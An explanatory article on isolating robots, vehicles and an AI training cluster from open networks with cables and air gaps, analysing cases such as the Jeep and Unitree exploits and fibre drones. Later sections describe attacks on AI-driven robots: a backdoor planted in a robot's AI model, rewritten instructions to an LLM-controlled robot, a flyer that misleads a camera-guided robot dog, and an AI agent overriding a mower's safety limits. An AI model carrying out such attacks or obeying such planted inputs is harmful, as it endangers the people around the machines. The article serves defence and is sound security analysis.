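# Tethering robots and vehicles, and physically isolating computers, from open networks

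## What a tether and an air gap are

A tether is a cable that joins a mobile machine to a base. An air gap is a physical separation between a computer system and every outside network, with no wired or wireless interface between them. Engineers use both to keep machines off open networks, which are networks that people outside the operator's control can reach, chiefly the internet but also the public mobile phone network. This removes routes an intruder could use to take control of a machine or copy its data. However, a tethered robot can travel only as far as its cable allows, and an air-gapped computer cannot download anything from outside networks.

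A tether may carry data, power, mechanical load or several of these at once. The mains lead on an electric lawnmower is a simple tether that carries power and limits how far the mower can go. Deep-sea robots have more elaborate tethers. NOAA's *Remotely Operated Vehicles (ROVs)*, a guide from the US ocean and atmosphere agency, describes an eight-kilometre steel cable that runs from the ship Okeanos Explorer to a robot named Seirios. The cable carries power and control signals down and live video back up. A second tether connects Seirios to another robot, Deep Discoverer. Seirios absorbs the heave of the ship, which keeps Deep Discoverer steady.

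An older digital camera without Wi-Fi is a household example of an air-gapped device, because its pictures reach a computer only when someone carries the memory card over. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) gives a definition of an air gap that standards writers were still working from fifteen years later. It requires that the two systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them is not automated, so that data crosses only by hand and under human control. Shirey's example is a person walking a disk from one computer to another across a room.

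The international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention, and treats it as a matter of degree. An autonomous system is a machine or program with a good deal of that ability, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that steers itself around a room. Autonomy and tethering are separate properties, although ocean science tends to associate autonomy with having no tether. NOAA's *What is an AUV?* describes an autonomous underwater vehicle as having no physical connection to its operator, and a remotely operated vehicle as having a cable and a human driver. But an engineer can also put a self-steering robot on a cable, to supply power or avoid sending its data wirelessly. An autonomous underwater vehicle, though untethered, still takes instructions from operators on a vessel or ashore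 about where and when to go.

### Two machines and what their links carry

ISO lists inspection among the professional tasks of service robots. In a typical case, a wheeled robot makes a round of the pumps and pipes in a chemical plant several times a day, films the gauges, takes temperatures and sends its recordings to a control room. Staff there can stop it or send it back for a second look. The manufacturer issues new software every few months.

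The other machine is a stationary cluster, a room of several hundred servers on a fast internal network, which an AI developer uses to train and test AI models. Engineers submit jobs, and the servers return logs and test scores. The jobs need software packages, most of which come from public collections on the internet. In some tests, the model writes and runs code. The most valuable thing in the room is the file containing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model.

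At both sites, commands and software updates come in and data goes out. It helps to consider each of these flows separately. The plant's staff would say their robot needs a connection, but they may find that only the commands and video have to be live, and only as far as the control room, while the updates could wait for a technician's visit. The cluster, by contrast, could take commands from its engineers at a terminal in the same building, but it constantly needs new packages.

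The harms also differ in kind. Hijacking means that an unauthorised party takes control of a machine's actions, for example by driving the robot into a pipe rack or running their own jobs on the cluster's chips. Loss of service means that the machine stops doing its work, whether because of an attacker or a snapped cable. Data exposure means that information, such as film of the plant's layout or a copy of the weights, reaches people who have no right to it.

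These harms do not match the flows one to one. An intruder can hijack the machine with false commands or, more thoroughly, with a doctored update that changes the machine's own program. Outgoing data can expose information, and an intruder who has hijacked the machine can choose what it sends. A measure can also reduce one harm and worsen another. If the plant removes the robot's radio and relies on a cable, outsiders lose one way to seize the robot, but the cable can snag on a valve handle and end the robot's shift.

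Shirey's glossary separates active attacks, which try to alter a system or affect its operation, from passive ones, which try only to learn something from it. Eavesdropping on the robot's video is passive and may leave no sign. The glossary also distinguishes attacks by outsiders from attacks by insiders, who misuse their authorised access. Tethers and air gaps work mainly against outsiders. An insider such as a technician with a key to the server room can already reach the isolated computers.

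Jamming and spoofing are two attacks on radio. Jamming drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it, which usually causes loss of service. Spoofing sends false signals that a machine accepts as real. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can give a drone a false position. This can amount to hijacking, since the drone will steer itself to the wrong place without anyone touching its command link.

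### Rules in software

The usual way to protect a computer from an open network is a software restriction, which is a rule or setting that blocks traffic the hardware could carry. For example, guest Wi-Fi in an office lets visitors browse the web but not reach the printers.

The most familiar kind is the firewall. NIST's *firewall* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives half a dozen definitions, including a device or program that controls traffic between networks or machines with differing levels of security. Many people have the version that NIST's *personal firewall* entry describes, a program on a laptop that monitors and controls what goes in and out. One of the definitions in the *firewall* entry compares a firewall to a fire door, which limits how far damage can spread, but a firewall still lets some traffic through.

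Firewalls often use an allowlist, a list of the only destinations or services that a confined system may contact. A child's phone uses an allowlist if it can call only the numbers a parent has entered. A proxy relays requests. Barracuda, a network security firm, defines the common kind as an intermediary between clients under an administrator's control and areas outside that control. For example, a school might use one server to fetch every web page its pupils request.

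A sandbox is a confined environment in which untrusted code, or an AI agent, runs. A browser tab, for example, lets code from a web page draw on the screen but not freely read the files on the disk. NIST's *Sandbox* entry mentions limits on file and network access as typical. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software, with its own operating system, like the copy of Windows that some people run in a window on a Mac. It can serve as a sandbox, and the AI cluster might well use virtual machines for the tests in which a model runs its own code.

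A firewall counts as a software restriction even when it is a separate box in a rack, because the cables on both sides of it are live and only its rules keep traffic from passing.

### A blocked path and an absent path

All these restrictions block traffic on a path that exists. Physical isolation removes the path.

Traffic can get past a firewall if somebody mistypes a rule, the firewall's software has a flaw, or an administrator grants an exception and forgets about it. An attacker can exploit any of these from another continent, and the equipment looks the same afterwards. If there is no path to the machine, a mistyped rule lets nothing through because no traffic arrives, and somebody has to go to the machine and connect something to create a path.

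Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, argued that it should be possible to defeat an air gap only by physical manipulation that leaves tangible evidence, such as a cable that should not be there or a switch in an unexpected position. He was writing on a mailing list of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets security rules for certificate authorities, the organisations whose certificates vouch for the identity of websites. Ben Wilson had suggested adding the words "or wirelessly" to Shirey's definition, which mentions only physical connection. Josefowitz worried that readers might then think they could rule out wireless connections just by changing a setting.

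It is a good test, but it works only if somebody looks. If an intruder plugs in a cable at midnight and removes it at six, the cable can be seen only during those six hours. The test also helps explain why radios cause more trouble than sockets. An empty network socket does nothing until a person plugs in a cable, whereas a radio needs no cable, and while its chip has power, only software prevents it from connecting.

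The CA/Browser Forum's later *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2025) defines air-gapped as physically and logically separated, disconnected and isolated from all other systems. An authority may ordinarily divide its networks with firewalls, physically separate networks or other means. Its root systems, which hold the keys on which its other certificates depend, must be on networks physically separate from everything else. Physical access to them requires at least two authorised people, because without a network path the main remaining way to attack them is in person. Not every root system has to be air-gapped, since the definitions allow for root systems that are air-gapped "and otherwise".

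Sellers use the term more loosely. IBM's *What is an air gap?* lists physical, logical and cloud air gaps, and describes the logical and cloud versions as less secure but easier to update. A logical air gap is just a software restriction. No authority settles the definition, and NIST's *Glossary* warns against treating its entries as official or preferred. Buyers of an "air-gapped" system should ask what hardware still connects it to anything else.

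### The far end of the cable

A tether determines only how the machine connects to its base. The base may still be connected to an open network, so a tether alone does not isolate the machine.

The ship Okeanos Explorer shows how far a path can extend. According to NOAA's *Telepresence Technology*, its 2.4-metre satellite dish sends data and live video to a hub on shore, which passes them over the internet to research centres, classrooms and home computers. Commands can also come from shore. Ocean News' *Piloting ROV from Shore Opens New Possibilities for Deep-Ocean Exploration* reports that on 1 March 2022 an engineer in Rhode Island piloted the robot Deep Discoverer for more than an hour over a boulder field in the Straits of Florida, about 2,575 kilometres away and 1,800 metres down. The engineer could see the robot respond on video within 1.25 seconds of starting a movement.

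This was a planned test with a full crew aboard, and there was no attack. But although the robot was on a cable throughout, a person far from the ship steered it over a satellite link. An intruder who got past the protections on that link and the ship's network could have reached the same controls.

Fitting a tether also doesn't remove the machine's existing wireless links. If the plant's inspection robot gets a tether but keeps the Wi-Fi module that technicians use for maintenance, or the mobile modem through which the manufacturer collects fault reports, those links are as open as before. Anyone assessing a tethered machine has to trace the cable through every device at its far end and list the radios on board.

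### Four hard cases

A laptop with Wi-Fi switched off in the settings menu is not air-gapped, because its path to the network is only blocked. No traffic flows, and for an afternoon's work the effect may be the same as an air gap, but any program with enough privileges can switch the radio back on without changing how the laptop looks from the outside. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* describes an air-gapped computer as "incapable" of connecting. Removing the wireless card, including Bluetooth, and leaving the network socket empty would make the laptop meet that description. A slider on the case that cuts power to the radio would probably pass Josefowitz's test as well. Many laptops instead have a key that only signals the operating system to turn the radio off, which is equivalent to using the settings menu.

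A drone that flies on an optical fibre from an online base station is tethered but not isolated. Its command link has no radio signal to jam, but an intruder who reaches the base station over the internet can send commands down the fibre, as the engineer in Rhode Island did by invitation. If the operator takes the base station offline and the drone carries no radios, the drone and the base together are air-gapped. It would be odd to call the drone alone air-gapped, because it still has a live data link to the base. Somebody therefore has to define the boundary of the isolated system before anyone can check whether it is air-gapped.

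The AI cluster is the case most likely to mislead a careful person. Its servers have no route to the internet, and an engineer who tries to open a website from one of them gets an error. But the servers get their software packages from an internal store, which other departments also use, and the store downloads new packages from the internet on request. Traffic can therefore cross in two hops, because a request from the cluster causes the store to send a request outside. Anyone who controls the store, or finds a flaw in it, can pass much more. The arrangement fails both parts of Shirey's definition, because a wire runs to the store and the exchange is automatic. The developer has a software restriction with the store as its proxy. It may be a good one, but it is only as strong as the store. For a related problem, the CA/Browser Forum requires every system on the same network as a certificate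 authority's infrastructure to have equivalent security.

The last case is an offline machine that a technician updates with a USB stick. This fully meets Shirey's definition of an air gap, with the stick in place of the disk that someone carries across the room. While the machine runs, no outsider can send it a command, and it cannot send data out in real time. But the stick brings software in, and it can carry data out if it goes back to an online computer. The gap does not stop an update that was already malicious when the technician copied it. Operators restrict this route with inspection or with data diodes, hardware that passes data in only one direction. Researchers have also looked for covert channels, paths that carry information although nobody built them for it. The plant's robot needs the stick only twice a year, which is a small exposure that a technician can watch. If a cluster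 needs new packages every day, the stick is used so often that it amounts to a slow network link operated by a person.

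## Which attacks on vehicles and robots a cable stops

A data cable replaces only the radio link that carries live commands and video. An engineer first has to list every connection on the machine, including unused ones, to find out which attacks the cable will stop.

### The list of connections

Eight kinds of connection cover most robots and vehicles.

| Connection | Ordinary use | What an attacker gains |
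|---|---|---|
| Control radio | Live commands and video between machine and operator | Can stop the work by jamming, steer with false commands or watch the video |
| Mobile modem | Fault reports, remote support and updates over the public phone network | A route to the machine from any distance |
| Wi-Fi | Maintenance and file transfer, sometimes control | Access from the car park, or from any computer on the same site network |
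| Bluetooth | First set-up from a phone | Access from nearby, sometimes with full control |
| Satellite positioning | Finding the machine's position outdoors | Can mislead the steering, or leave the machine without a position |
| Supplier's cloud | User accounts, phone apps, stored maps, updates | Possible access to every machine the supplier serves |
| Base station | The operator's controls and recordings, and the far end of any cable | Everything the operator can see and do |
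| Service port | Repairs and loading of software | Deep control, for someone standing beside the machine |

The supplier's cloud servers reach the machine through the modem, the Wi-Fi or the base station. They still need their own line in the list, because an attacker can use a flaw there to get into thousands of machines without going near any of them.

Owners tend to undercount the connections their vehicles and robots have. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) listed seven wireless systems in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that receive outside signals, including the tyre-pressure sensors and the feature that displays a radio station's name. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, had Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, a satellite receiver, permanent links to outside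 servers and exposed debugging connectors.

Radios and network connections deserve attention before physical access to the hardware. In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), an attacker could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required touching the hardware. Researchers chose which flaws to look for and publish, so the figures don't show how often attackers use each route.

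### A car with a phone connection

The best-known takeover of a vehicle, a Jeep, came through a mobile modem. Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive and Charlie Miller of Twitter had compared the designs of many vehicles in 2014. The Jeep was one of three they picked out for having many outside connections, a simple internal layout and plenty of computer-controlled features. Carmakers had responded to earlier demonstrations, including the pair's own, by pointing out that the researchers had physical access to the cars. This time Miller and Valasek attacked an unaltered car from a distance.

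The researchers got into the Jeep through its radio and touchscreen unit, which had its own connection to the Sprint mobile network. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, said that some of these units appeared to run services that accepted connections from that network. An attacker therefore needed access to Sprint's network but not physical access to the car. The unit was also connected to both of the Jeep's internal networks, one of which linked the brakes, steering and transmission. It could not command those parts directly, so the researchers had to alter a second chip. The attack could then reach vulnerable vehicles anywhere in the United States.

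The researchers could usually take over the brakes and steering only at low speed, because those parts did not accept the diagnostic messages needed to control them above roughly 5 to 10 miles per hour. The attack was still dangerous. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive for the magazine Wired in which the researchers disabled the transmission and later the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway.

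Fiat Chrysler recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. The company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), describes two remedies. Owners could install new software from 16 July 2015, and on 22 July the mobile carrier closed the long-range route from its own side. (Valasek and Miller date the carrier's block to 24 July.) A short-range route of about 30 metres remained, which the company said affected only the 3 per cent or so of owners who subscribed to the car's mobile hotspot. The carrier's block protected every car at once, even if the owner had done nothing, but it was a software restriction that left the modem in place.

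The filing also stated that the attack required physical access to a vehicle and a long period of work, while Valasek and Miller wrote that it required no physical interaction. Both descriptions are fair, because the researchers needed a Jeep of their own to study beforehand but did not need to touch the victim's to carry out the attack.

The company mailed owners the new software on USB sticks. It took two years, but 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles (nearly 99 per cent) had the remedy by July 2017, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). When NHTSA opened its own query into the recall, it listed the researchers' demonstration but no crashes, injuries or complaints.

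### Robots that strangers could command from nearby

Bluetooth has a much shorter range than a phone network, but it can give an attacker just as much access. Owners set up a Unitree robot by using a phone to send it the name and password of a Wi-Fi network over Bluetooth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the robot did not properly check what it received, so anyone in Bluetooth range could run their own commands on it with full administrator rights. The secret keys meant to protect the exchange were the same in every unit.

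IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* lists the affected models as the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The researchers warned that one infected robot could search for others in range and take them over. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

The same study found that the G1 sent data to an outside server without notifying its operator. During ten minutes of recording on 9 September 2025, the robot sent status reports of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes. They contained the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and a list of running services.

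The paper calls the robot a covert surveillance node. Its microphones and cameras could be used for surveillance, but the researchers wrote that their limited inspection could not confirm that they were. A later survey, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), nevertheless describes the G1 repeatedly capturing audio and sending it to distant servers. The traffic figures don't settle the question either way. The researchers measured about one megabit per second to the main server, thousands of times more than a 4.5-kilobyte report every five minutes would need, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

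Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops security software for robots and so has an interest in alarming results. Unitree replied in a statement quoted by PC Gamer that it collects no private or sensitive data without the user's authorisation. On 29 September the company added that it had completed most of the fixes, according to Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*.

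A plant manager can worry about the robot's network link without determining what data it carried. Mayoral-Vilches's longer account, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), describes a program on the G1 that fetches updates and receives commands from outside. Whoever controls the servers the program connects to may be able to command the robot as well as collect information from it.

On 27 August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, published two more ways to take full control of one version of the robot, the G1 EDU. One started over Bluetooth and relied on a mistake in Unitree's cloud, which would release a robot's key material to anyone with a valid Unitree account, even if they didn't own that robot (The Hacker News, *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Unitree had corrected this in July. Laflamme showed the attack spreading from one robot to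 another, but only with two robots in one room. Unitree reportedly released firmware on 1 September that blocks the attack, although Laflamme had not checked it himself, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

Laflamme's other route needed no Bluetooth. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*, points out that an attacker could use it through the robot's own Wi-Fi or a wired Ethernet connection. Putting the robot on a network cable would have left that route open.

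### Flaws in the supplier's cloud

The largest exposures of 2026 involved no attack on any individual machine. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to drive his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the credentials for his own machine also gave him live camera feeds, microphone audio and maps from nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries. DJI deployed fixes on 8 and 10 February 2026. According to DroneXL (2026), the encryption had worked, but DJI's server lacked the access controls to keep one customer's data from another.

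Shark's vacuums had a similar fault. A researcher known as tokay0 bought two and found that he could use the digital certificate from one to command the other. On models with the hardware for it, he could also get the live camera feed, stored home map and Wi-Fi password. Over 24 hours he saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers, but he did not take over those machines, and there is no public evidence that criminals did. SharkNinja fixed the fault on its servers in July. In October, Azdoufal found another case at Energize Lab, which makes small robots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could access 13 million conversations.

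Cars have the same weakness. Sada El-Balad's Arabic report *Hacking Cars with Only the Number Plate* (2026) describes how Shubham Shah and Sam Curry started from a number plate and worked through an unnamed carmaker's servers until they could act as the car's owner. They could unlock the doors, start the engine and see the car's location in Australia and North America, but they could not steer, brake or accelerate. The carmaker fixed the flaws about two hours after their report, whereas each Jeep had needed new software. A supplier can repair a central server quickly, but a flaw there exposes every customer until it is fixed.

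Some fleet flaws affect movement. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes an AI agent that combined 38 flaws in a Hookii robotic lawnmower to override its safety limits and its geofence, the virtual boundary that keeps it on the lawn. The flaws exposed at least 267 devices. The finding needs independent confirmation because the paper uses it as the undefended baseline for a robot-security product.

A control cable would not have prevented any of these cases if the machine had kept its connection to the supplier. Even with a wire to its owner's controller, the robot vacuum would have been connected over the home Wi-Fi to the server with the fault.

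### False satellite positions

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. An attacker can imitate, or spoof, the open civilian signals because their format is public, and a receiver may accept the imitation if it is strong enough.

Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico, in June 2012. The hovering drone responded as though it was drifting upwards and descended, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground. In 2013 the group used its equipment aboard the yacht White Rose of Drachs, with the captain's agreement, to move the ship off course while the bridge display showed it on the planned line. Both demonstrations are by one group and more than a decade old, and they don't show how well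 a current receiver would resist, but neither attack required access to the machine's command link.

A cable to the operator doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming of satellite navigation, because the machine still receives the satellite signals by radio. It does make an attack somewhat easier for the operator to notice, since video keeps arriving over the cable and may show a wall where the map shows a road. A tether strong enough to bear a load also limits how far a misled machine can travel. The surest remedy is to navigate without satellite signals. For example, an inspection robot that navigates indoors with cameras and a laser scanner doesn't need a satellite receiver there, so a technician can disconnect it.

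### What a cable removes

A cable clearly protects against attacks on the control radio. If commands and video travel only by wire, a jammer has no command signal to block, and an outside intruder has no radio channel for sending false commands.

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that armed forces and security teams use. In version 5.5.0 of its controller app, anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop without a login. Another flaw let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and stop them from regaining control. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026 that INCIBE's advisory listed no fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on large AI models, describes a related attack in which someone between a robot and its remote control station imitates legitimate messages and keeps a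 hijacked session alive. If the plant replaces the radio with a cable inside its own walls, an outsider must first reach the cable or a device at either end.

The largest field test of this idea is the war in Ukraine, where both armies fly drones on optical fibre. Each drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it, carrying commands to the drone and video back to the operator. According to *Tethered and Unstoppable* (McNabb, 2025), Russia began rapidly expanding its use of these drones in spring 2024, and Ukraine followed.

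Makers and operators of these drones describe the protection in absolute terms. McNabb quotes a claim of "complete protection from electronic warfare" from a Moscow Times article, in which Russian engineers also called the drones a game changer. Ukrainian units have praised their reliability, and testers of a domestic model reported near-perfect video and control even in woods. None of these accounts gives the number of flights, the strength of the jamming, or the share of drones that reached their targets with and without fibre. Makers also have a commercial interest in praising their drones, and armies publicise successful strikes more readily than failures.

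Braszko's *Fiber Optic Drones* (2025) is more useful because he had no product to promote. He wrote it for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, a US Army body, and judged disruption of the command link negligible. But he too relied partly on social media posts and published no measured success rates. The countermeasures he suggests are probably better evidence, because none of them jams the link. They are listening for the heavier drone's louder propellers, hanging nets, luring the drone around obstacles until the fibre breaks, and running out to cut the line. Together with the physics and the adoption of fibre by both sides, this makes a strong case that fibre defeats jamming of commands and video, but it doesn't show how many drones are lost for other reasons.

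Two of McNabb's claims are too broad. The first is that the drones are effectively immune to spoofing as well as jamming. This is true of false commands, and a pilot who steers entirely by video may not need satellite positions, but a self-steering drone with a satellite receiver could still be given false positions. The second is that the drones emit no radio signals. Braszko notes weak emissions from the onboard electronics and a small leak of radio energy near the operator. Both are hard to detect, but they matter to an army that hides its pilots.

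McNabb expects future drones to combine fibre and radio. A drone with both could keep flying after its fibre snaps, but it would bring back the radio link that the fibre was supposed to replace. The same choice may arise at the plant if a supplier offers automatic fallback to Wi-Fi. An intruder could then force the robot onto Wi-Fi by cutting its cable.

### What gets past the cable

Radios left in a cabled machine are the simplest problem. A G1 with a control cable would still have had the 2025 flaw if its Bluetooth worked. As with the laptop, the technician should remove the Bluetooth module rather than switch it off in a menu.

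The base station is harder to deal with because it can't be removed. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) tested a Reachy Mini Lite, a small robot that connects to a Windows PC by USB cable. A program on the PC managed the instructions given to the language model that produced the robot's speech. In one mode, this program accepted requests without a password from any device that could reach the PC over the network, including over Wi-Fi. An attacker nearby could rewrite the instructions without the operator being notified. The cable didn't prevent this because it delivered whatever the PC sent.

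A PC with no network connection would not have received those requests. If the control room needs the robot's pictures on office computers, the plant has to decide whether that convenience is worth opening a path from the office network to the robot's controls.

Supplier software can be faulty even if no connection leads outside. MiR makes mobile robots for factories and warehouses. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), an entry in a public database of flaws, records that anyone on a MiR robot's network, wired or wireless, could take its stored data, including indoor maps. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that the robot's control software was open to every network interface, including open wired ones. A visitor who could plug a laptop into one of those sockets might have needed no further permission.

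Malicious software can also arrive in a legitimate update or component. *SoK* describes experiments in which researchers hid a backdoor, a concealed way to trigger unwanted behaviour, in an add-on to the AI model that issued a robot's commands. They found that corrupting the structured commands was more reliable than corrupting the model's ordinary-language reasoning, because the corruption persisted when the commands were turned into movement. A technician who carried such a component to the robot on a USB stick would install the backdoor even if the robot had no outside connection. Isolation could still help afterwards by preventing the backdoor from sending information to its author or receiving new orders, but it would not stop the backdoor from acting on a trigger already inside it.

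A newer kind of attack uses the robot's camera. At a security conference in Taiwan in 2026, the firm VicOne showed a robot dog that used an AI model to respond to pictures. It made a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and took a fighting stance at a picture of a boxer. iThome's *When Physical AI Enters Reality, One Flyer Can Make a Robot Throw Punches* (2026) reports that a researcher then covered the woman's picture with a conference flyer that had words about combat in large type, and the dog raised its fists. VicOne sells robot security and had trained the model for the demonstration, so the result doesn't show how easily other robots could be fooled. But no network measure can block this kind of input, because a robot that inspects gauges, for example, has to look at what is in front of it.

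A cable also doesn't stop attacks by someone with physical access. Anyone with the key to the robot's cover can still connect to the service port, swap a component or plug in a new radio. The cable may even make such attacks easier by adding a connector to the outside of the machine.

### The risks a cable brings

An attacker can stop a tethered robot by cutting its cable with pliers, whereas jamming a radio link takes a transmitter and some knowledge of the signal. Accidents can also sever the cable, as when a fibre catches on a building or the drone's own propeller. The robot therefore needs a safe response to a lost link. For a wheeled inspection robot, this usually means stopping where it is and sounding an alarm, unless it would block an escape route.

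Braszko calls the risk of interception on a fibre drone "virtually nonexistent". This is plausible for a short flight over a battlefield, where an eavesdropper would have to find a hair-thin line and tap it before the drone arrived. A cable that lies in a plant for years gives an intruder much more time. Someone who reaches a copper network cable can insert a small device at a connector, and someone who reaches an optical fibre can bend it sharply and read the light that leaks out with a detector. A plant that moves from radio to cable should therefore keep encryption between the robot and the base, so that the video stays private even if somebody taps the line, and authentication, so that each end can reject messages the other did not send.

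The cable can also reveal where its user is. Braszko writes that fibres glint in the light and that several leading from the same place can reveal a launch site. Online accounts he cites say the fibres are clearly visible in infrared too. Even if a drone pilot gives off almost no radio signal, the fibre on the ground can lead to the pilot's trench. The plant can mostly deal with this problem by locking up the base station, since an intruder who follows the cable will find it.

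### The inspection robot's remedies

For the plant's robot, the operator might answer each attack as follows.

| Attack | Does a data cable stop it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming or false commands on the control radio | Yes, if the radio is gone | Remove the radio and refuse automatic fallback to wireless |
| Eavesdropping on the video | Over the air, yes; on the cable, no | Encrypt the link and inspect the connectors |
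| Satellite jamming or spoofing | No | Navigate by camera and laser scanner; disconnect the receiver |
| Entry through Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or the mobile modem | No | Remove the modules |
| A flaw in the supplier's cloud | No | Close every route to the cloud, including through the base |
| An intruder at the base station | No | Use a dedicated computer with no path to an open network |
| A faulty or malicious update | No | Verify its origin and try it on a spare robot first |
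| A person at the service port | No | Lock the cover and control who has the key |
| Misleading text or pictures in camera view | No | Set limits on speed and movement that the AI model cannot change |
| Cutting the cable | No, the cable creates this risk | Protect the route and make the robot stop safely |

A tether isolates a machine from open networks only under two conditions. The machine must have no radio or receiver that works or that software could switch back on. The base must not connect to an open network, either directly or through another computer. If a plant removes every radio and receiver from a robot but leaves the control-room PC on an office network that connects to the internet, an intruder who gets into that PC can control the robot through its cable.

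## Choosing a cable and counting the range and movement it costs

Replacing a control radio with a cable is useful only if the cable can follow the machine to where it works. Engineers choose among four kinds. An optical fibre carries data, a pair of copper wires carries power, a hybrid cable carries both in one jacket, and a safety line carries only mechanical load.

| Cable | Typical length | Weight | Endurance | Typical use |
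|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre, data only | 5 to 25 km on fibre drones | About 50 to 70 g per kilometre, plus the spool | As long as the machine's own battery | One-way military drones |
| Copper, power only | Up to about 150 m on drones | About 6 g per metre for a thin pair of bare wires, more with insulation | As long as the supply at the base | Drones that hover for hours and keep a radio for commands |
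| Hybrid, power and data | 80 to 150 m on drones, kilometres under water | More than the copper pair alone | Hours to weeks | Airborne phone masts, surveillance, deep-sea robots |
| Safety line, load only | Whatever the drop or slope requires | A few grams per metre for thin, high-strength cord | No effect on the battery | Preventing falls and runaway flights, recovering a dead machine |

A drone on a power cable or a safety line usually still takes its commands by radio, so an attacker can jam it as easily as a free-flying one. A buyer who wants a tether for security should check that it carries data.

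The fibre weights come from *Drone Fiber-Optic Tether (DFT)*, a product sheet that the American defence company L3Harris issued in May 2026. The 2 km pack weighs 235 g at take-off and the 25 km pack 1,600 g. The drone carries the pack, which gets lighter as the fibre pays out, so the 25 km pack weighs 265 g by the end. The fibre supplies no power, so the drone's battery has to lift the pack and still have enough energy for the flight.

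Hybrid cables for drones are far shorter because copper is heavy. *On the 3-D Placement of Airborne Base Stations Using Tethered UAVs* (Kishk, Bader and Alouini, 2019) listed four products then on sale, ranging from an 80 m cable with a flight time of more than ten hours to a 150 m cable with one of thirty days. Most battery drones at the time had to land within an hour. These figures are several years old, so a buyer should ask for newer ones and for the wind speed at which they hold. Power from the ground also lets a drone lift more, up to 60 kg in one commercial model.

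The Helikite, a cross between a kite and a helium balloon, needs no power to stay up, and its tether is only a safety line that keeps it from floating away. Any radio equipment it carries runs on a battery, which limits how long it is useful. Its lift can also depend on the wind. According to Kishk and colleagues, a 15-cubic-metre Helikite needs a wind of about 24 km/h to carry 12 kg, while a 34-cubic-metre one can carry up to 14 kg in still air.

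### How far fibre drones fly

Reports of fibre drones mix the cable lengths that units use every day with lengths that a maker has tried only once or just offers for sale. A sensible figure for ordinary use is about 20 km. TASS's *Russian fiber optic drones have operating range up to 50 km* quotes a Russian maintenance commander who said that spools generally range from 5 to 25 km, though his side also uses 50 km ones. In February 2026, Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* put the range at over 30 km and mentioned one Ukrainian unit with a model that reaches about 40 km.

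The 50 km drone began as a prototype, but both armies now appear to have used it in combat. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, confirmed Russian use in November 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov* (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Russia fields jam resistant 50km fiber optic drones* describes Russia's use as isolated cases in the Donetsk region. The following month the Ukrainian company Ptashka Drones published footage of strikes with a 50 km coil, according to Militarnyi's *Ptashka Drones Achieves 50 km Range with Successful Fiber Optic Drone Use* (2025). A video of a strike doesn't show how much fibre had left the spool, and both governments have reasons to exaggerate the range. However, RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) quotes an expert in London who also mentions recorded cases of 50 km.

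There is little evidence for anything longer. In December 2025 Russian accounts claimed a successful test with 65 km of fibre. Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* traced their pictures to a Chinese-Russian spool maker, which has an obvious interest in the claim. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reported that by November 2026 a Chinese company was selling reels of 70, 80 and 100 km in Russia at 300 yuan per kilometre. The longest costs about $4,515, but its sale doesn't show that a drone has flown 100 km.

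Weight is one obstacle. At the weight per kilometre of L3Harris' 25 km pack, 50 km of fibre would weigh about 2.7 kg without its housing, and 100 km would weigh twice that. Fedorov called the 50 km drones heavy, vulnerable to wind and prone to snagging their cables. L3Harris' product sheet, however, says there are no limits on turns or speed. It also advertises lengths of more than 25 km, but lists weights and signal losses only for packs up to 25 km.

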